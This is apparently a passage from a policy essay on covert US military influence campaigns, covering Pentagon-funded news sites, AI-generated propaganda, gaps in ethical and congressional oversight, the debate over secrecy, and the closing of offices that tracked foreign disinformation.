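The Pentagon seems to have changed its methods since 2022. In 2026, DiResta identified a network of seven news websites that share code and had published in Arabic, Farsi, Spanish, Russian and other languages. General Dynamics Information Technology, a contractor that has run Pentagon propaganda sites since 2008, was paying for their Google ads. Paying for ads doesn't prove who controls the content, but some of the sites also share a tracking code with an older site that openly named US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, as its sponsor.

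The sites seem to have gained readers by paying to promote their articles instead of using fake accounts. Posts from their main accounts had more than 67 million views on X. One Latin American site, Entorno Diario, had more than 56 million views from 227 posts, while its English-language account had 2,426 views from 135 posts of similar material. X has no complete public archive of advertisements, so DiResta had to infer the payments there from patterns like this. Views are weak evidence of influence, since someone who scrolls past a promoted post may count as a viewer.

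The articles were mostly accurate. DiResta checked 42 from Entorno Diario with the help of two language models and found only one major factual error. The propaganda was mainly in what the site chose to cover and how it connected the facts. About 70% of its articles mentioned China, and none seemed to present China's activity in the region favourably. One article linked a woman's murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company that was late delivering a hospital, because the ambulance had to take her to one further away.

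A fact-checking detector would pass nearly all of this. Readers used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to check whether the posts were true. In the replies that DiResta reviewed, Grok assessed individual claims but never mentioned that the US government had paid for the site. Only one user in the data set correctly identified the funder.

The sites disclose their American government funding only on an "About" page. The Intercept's *These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations* (2026) found no such disclosure on the Instagram accounts of two of the sites. One also published a video with a newsreader that experts said was probably AI-generated.

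A newer site for Latin America, La Tilde, uses AI more heavily. A defence official quoted in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America* (2026) said it belongs to the special operations command for the region. The regional command that coordinates American forces there said it did not fund or operate the site. An AI-text detector flagged several articles as partly or wholly machine-written, though such detectors make mistakes. The quality is poor, and one image shows the White House missing several columns.

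### Rules for research and rules for operations

Suppose a university wants DARPA money to test two messages about a vaccine on 200 volunteers. Under the rules in the 2011 SMISC call for proposals, the university's ethics board first has to approve the study, which DARPA expected to take one to three months. A more senior military office then reviews it, which could take another three to six months. The team can't spend any of the money on research with people until both have approved. The volunteers normally have to give informed consent.

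Suppose a psychological operations unit posts the same two messages to 200,000 people in another country and keeps using the one that gets more replies. It has run much the same experiment, but it doesn't need anyone's consent, because the federal rules on human research exclude authorised operational activities that support defence or intelligence. Each agency decides which activities count.

Commanders, military lawyers and diplomats may still examine an operation, but they ask different questions from an ethics board. In 2020, the diplomats came closest to an ethics board's concerns because they considered how a frightening message would affect people during a pandemic. In peacetime, the Pentagon used to need approval from the US embassy in a country to run psychological operations there. Reuters reports that a secret 2019 order by Mark Esper, then defence secretary, gave competition with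 China and Russia the same priority as active combat, which allowed commanders to bypass the State Department.

The Pentagon has since withdrawn parts of that order. Commanders must again work closely with American diplomats in the country concerned, and the rules restrict messages aimed at whole populations. These changes address the main failure of 2020. But they are internal policy, so a defence secretary could presumably remove the diplomats' veto by secret order again, as one did in 2019.

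The Pentagon's publication rules didn't fill this gap in oversight either, because they didn't require anyone to consider whether a fraudster could use a published measure of persuasion. DARPA expected most SMISC work to be fundamental research, which scientists ordinarily publish, and did not anticipate "publication restrictions of any kind". Researchers would need permission to publish only if their work was likely to reveal important characteristics of military systems or manufacturing.

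Export controls restrict the transfer of certain military technology and technical information to foreigners, and DARPA planned to mention them in its SMISC contracts. They have a similar limit, because they generally do not cover published fundamental research. If a finished influence system is on a controlled list, they might stop a contractor from selling it to a foreign army, but anyone could still read the published papers behind it.

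### What lawmakers and auditors can do

American law bars the Pentagon from spending money on propaganda within the United States unless Congress has specifically authorised it. Reuters found no evidence that the anti-vaccine campaign had targeted Americans, so the ban probably did not apply. The ban also doesn't require messages to foreigners to be true.

The law is harder to enforce online, where articles cross borders. A user of an American conservative forum shared an article from Al-Fassel, one of the sites The Intercept investigated, on the day it was published. An academic journal and a Swedish defence research agency have cited the same site. If the government did not aim an article at Americans, it can say it obeyed the law even though Americans read the article.

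Congress has more power over foreign operations, and has used it both to permit and to monitor them. A 2019 law explicitly authorised clandestine military influence operations outside areas of active hostilities. It also requires the Pentagon to brief the congressional defence committees every quarter on significant information operations, including clandestine ones. The briefings cover the previous three months, so lawmakers may hear about a campaign only after people have read its messages. A member who objects to a secret operation can press the Pentagon in private or try to cut its budget, but can't easily tell voters why.

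Even cutting a programme's funding may not end it. In 2014 Congress stopped funding the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, a SOCOM programme of foreign-language news sites that Congress considered a failure. Many of the sites changed their names and continued under CENTCOM. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser, told The Intercept that such sites cost so little compared with the defence budget that they can continue with hardly any scrutiny.

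The Pentagon's inspector general can audit secret programmes and investigate complaints. The defence secretary can block an investigation that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence if blocking it is necessary to protect national security, but must then explain the decision to Congress. An audit, like a congressional briefing, usually comes too late to protect the people who received the messages.

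Auditors can also judge how well an operation hid its origin instead of whether it should have happened. The Pentagon's audit of the anti-vaccine campaign faulted General Dynamics for concealing the fake accounts sloppily and military leaders for failing to control their contractors, according to a person familiar with it. In February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services, Reuters reported. Better concealment would make a campaign less embarrassing for the Pentagon, but would also make it harder for a company like Facebook to notice the accounts and complain.

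### The argument over secrecy

The military has serious reasons for wanting to influence foreign opinion. When a government says nothing, it leaves its opponents to explain its actions. FDD's *Rubio Instructs State Department To Actively Combat Adversarial Information Warfare* (2026) gives the example of Niger, where Russian operations helped stir up anti-American feeling. Niger ended its military agreement with the United States, which lost a base that had cost $280 million. The 2023 coup and local politics also mattered, so better American messages might not have saved the base.

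Supporters of AI systems add that people can't keep up with automated campaigns. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, told The Intercept that countering Chinese and Russian campaigns probably requires AI on a similar scale. Secrecy also has practical advantages. A message may persuade fewer people if they know it comes from a foreign army, and exposure can damage alliances or escalate a conflict. A local journalist who works with the Americans may also be in danger if anyone finds out.

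Some officials also hope that China and Russia would run fewer campaigns if they expected the United States to respond in kind. Secrecy conflicts with this aim because a government can't be deterred by retaliation it doesn't notice or can't trace, and if it can trace the retaliation, it can also expose it. Secret operations might still discourage an adversary by making its campaigns less successful, but there is little public evidence of that.

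Critics doubt that offensive and defensive tools can be kept apart. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that they are "two sides of the same coin", and that an army that builds AI propaganda to answer its adversaries could use it exactly as they do. Khlaaf also warned that someone could hijack the agents, or the agents could produce material nobody intended. Brooking objects that such campaigns tend to be bad. A language model may tell officers who know little about a country what they already want to hear.

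The harm can also outlast the operation. In Pakistan, the CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination programme in its search for Osama bin Laden. When people discovered this, some turned against an unrelated polio campaign and attacked its health workers. Reuters says the backlash contributed to polio's return there.

Secrecy is easiest to defend when the target is an enemy force. Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official, told The Intercept that it would not be very worrying if foreign soldiers expected an American raid by helicopter on Wednesday when it was actually coming by boat on Tuesday. Secrecy is much harder to defend when the targets are civilians in a friendly country and the messages are about their health. They cannot consent and have no reason to suspect the military, and the secrecy keeps their own government from warning them.

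### Closing the offices that tracked foreign campaigns

While the Pentagon kept its own websites running, the US government closed or cut most of the offices that monitored foreign influence operations.

| Date | Office or programme | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Global Engagement Center, State Department | Congress did not extend its funding |
| February 2025 | Foreign Influence Task Force, FBI | The attorney general disbanded it |
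| February 2025 | Staff tracking disinformation at CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | The administration put them on leave |
| February to March 2025 | Minerva Research Initiative, Pentagon | The Pentagon ended it along with other social science research |
| April 2025 | Successor to the Global Engagement Center | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it |
| August 2025 | Foreign Malign Influence Center, intelligence agencies | The intelligence director reduced it and gave its functions to other offices |

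Rubio said the State Department office had silenced and censored Americans. But The Hill's *Rubio ends controversial State Department hub tracking foreign disinformation* reports that a federal appeals court had found no evidence that the office's officials coerced or influenced social media platforms. Officials who can label speech as foreign disinformation could misuse that power, so the fear of censorship has some basis. A rule against pressing platforms to remove Americans' posts would have addressed that fear without ending the monitoring of foreign governments.

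The Global Engagement Center was never very powerful. People who helped set it up told Defense One that it had too little money and authority, and that it needed permission from the State Department's country teams to support a campaign abroad (*Shuttering of State office leaves US largely defenseless against foreign influence warfare*, 2025). The government therefore lost more research than counter-messaging when the center closed. The center had also given grants to outside investigators such as Graphika, whose report helped expose the Pentagon's own accounts.

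The FBI task force had a more direct defensive role. Lawfare notes that it occasionally passed information about foreign operations to social media companies, which can see how accounts behave on their platforms but lack the government's intelligence about who is behind them. GMF's *What Just Happened* argues that the last cut eliminated the only remaining US federal body dedicated to tracking foreign interference. Some analysts presumably continued the work elsewhere. The effect on security is hard to measure because nobody can count the campaigns that went unnoticed as a result.

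The end of Minerva affected American influence operations as well as defences against foreign ones. The programme funded university research on social and political forces in regions important to the American military, and it was the main programme cut when the Pentagon scrapped 91 social science studies. A researcher who had worked with it told Defense One that countering Russian and Chinese operations requires social science "to figure out what actually persuades people". American propagandists could have used the same findings. Without them, they may be more likely to repeat the failures of 2022 and produce messages that hardly anyone wants to read. Civilian funding shrank too. Tech Policy Press' *The Downfall of the Global Engagement Center and Disappearing Guardrails Against Disinformation* reports that the National Science Foundation ended grants in April 2025.

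In 2026 the government resumed some of this work, with a larger role for the military. *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight ‘anti-American propaganda’* (Satter, 2026) describes a March cable in which Rubio told diplomats to counter foreign propaganda and to coordinate with the Pentagon's psychological operations units. He also told embassies to recruit local influencers, academics and community leaders. FDD welcomed the more assertive policy but warned of a backlash if people find the messages manipulative. A more critical article in Lawfare pointed out that the Defense Department's goals are very different from the State Department's.

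The arrangement could strengthen or weaken oversight. Diplomats who know about an operation early can object to it, which was difficult in 2020. But if Rubio expects them to help with the messages, they may be less willing to object, and people abroad may begin to suspect that any local activist who agrees with the embassy is part of a military campaign.

In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cyber and intelligence agencies to "mobilize every authorized asset, capability and partnership" to defend American elections, according to *Pentagon directs cyber, intelligence agencies to counter foreign election threats* (Oliverio, 2026). The order concerned election infrastructure. Protecting voting systems from hackers is a different task from recognising covert campaigns to change voters' minds, and most of the specialists in recognising such campaigns had lost their offices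 in 2025.

Hegseth also wants to enlarge the civilian office that oversees special operations forces. Myers (2026), in *The civilian office overseeing special operations forces could get $45 million budget*, reports that the office could have 100 staff if Congress supports the plan. A larger office could review SOCOM's influence campaigns before they begin and the AI systems SOCOM wants to buy. Its staff would also need the authority to stop campaigns in order to prevent another like the one in the Philippines.
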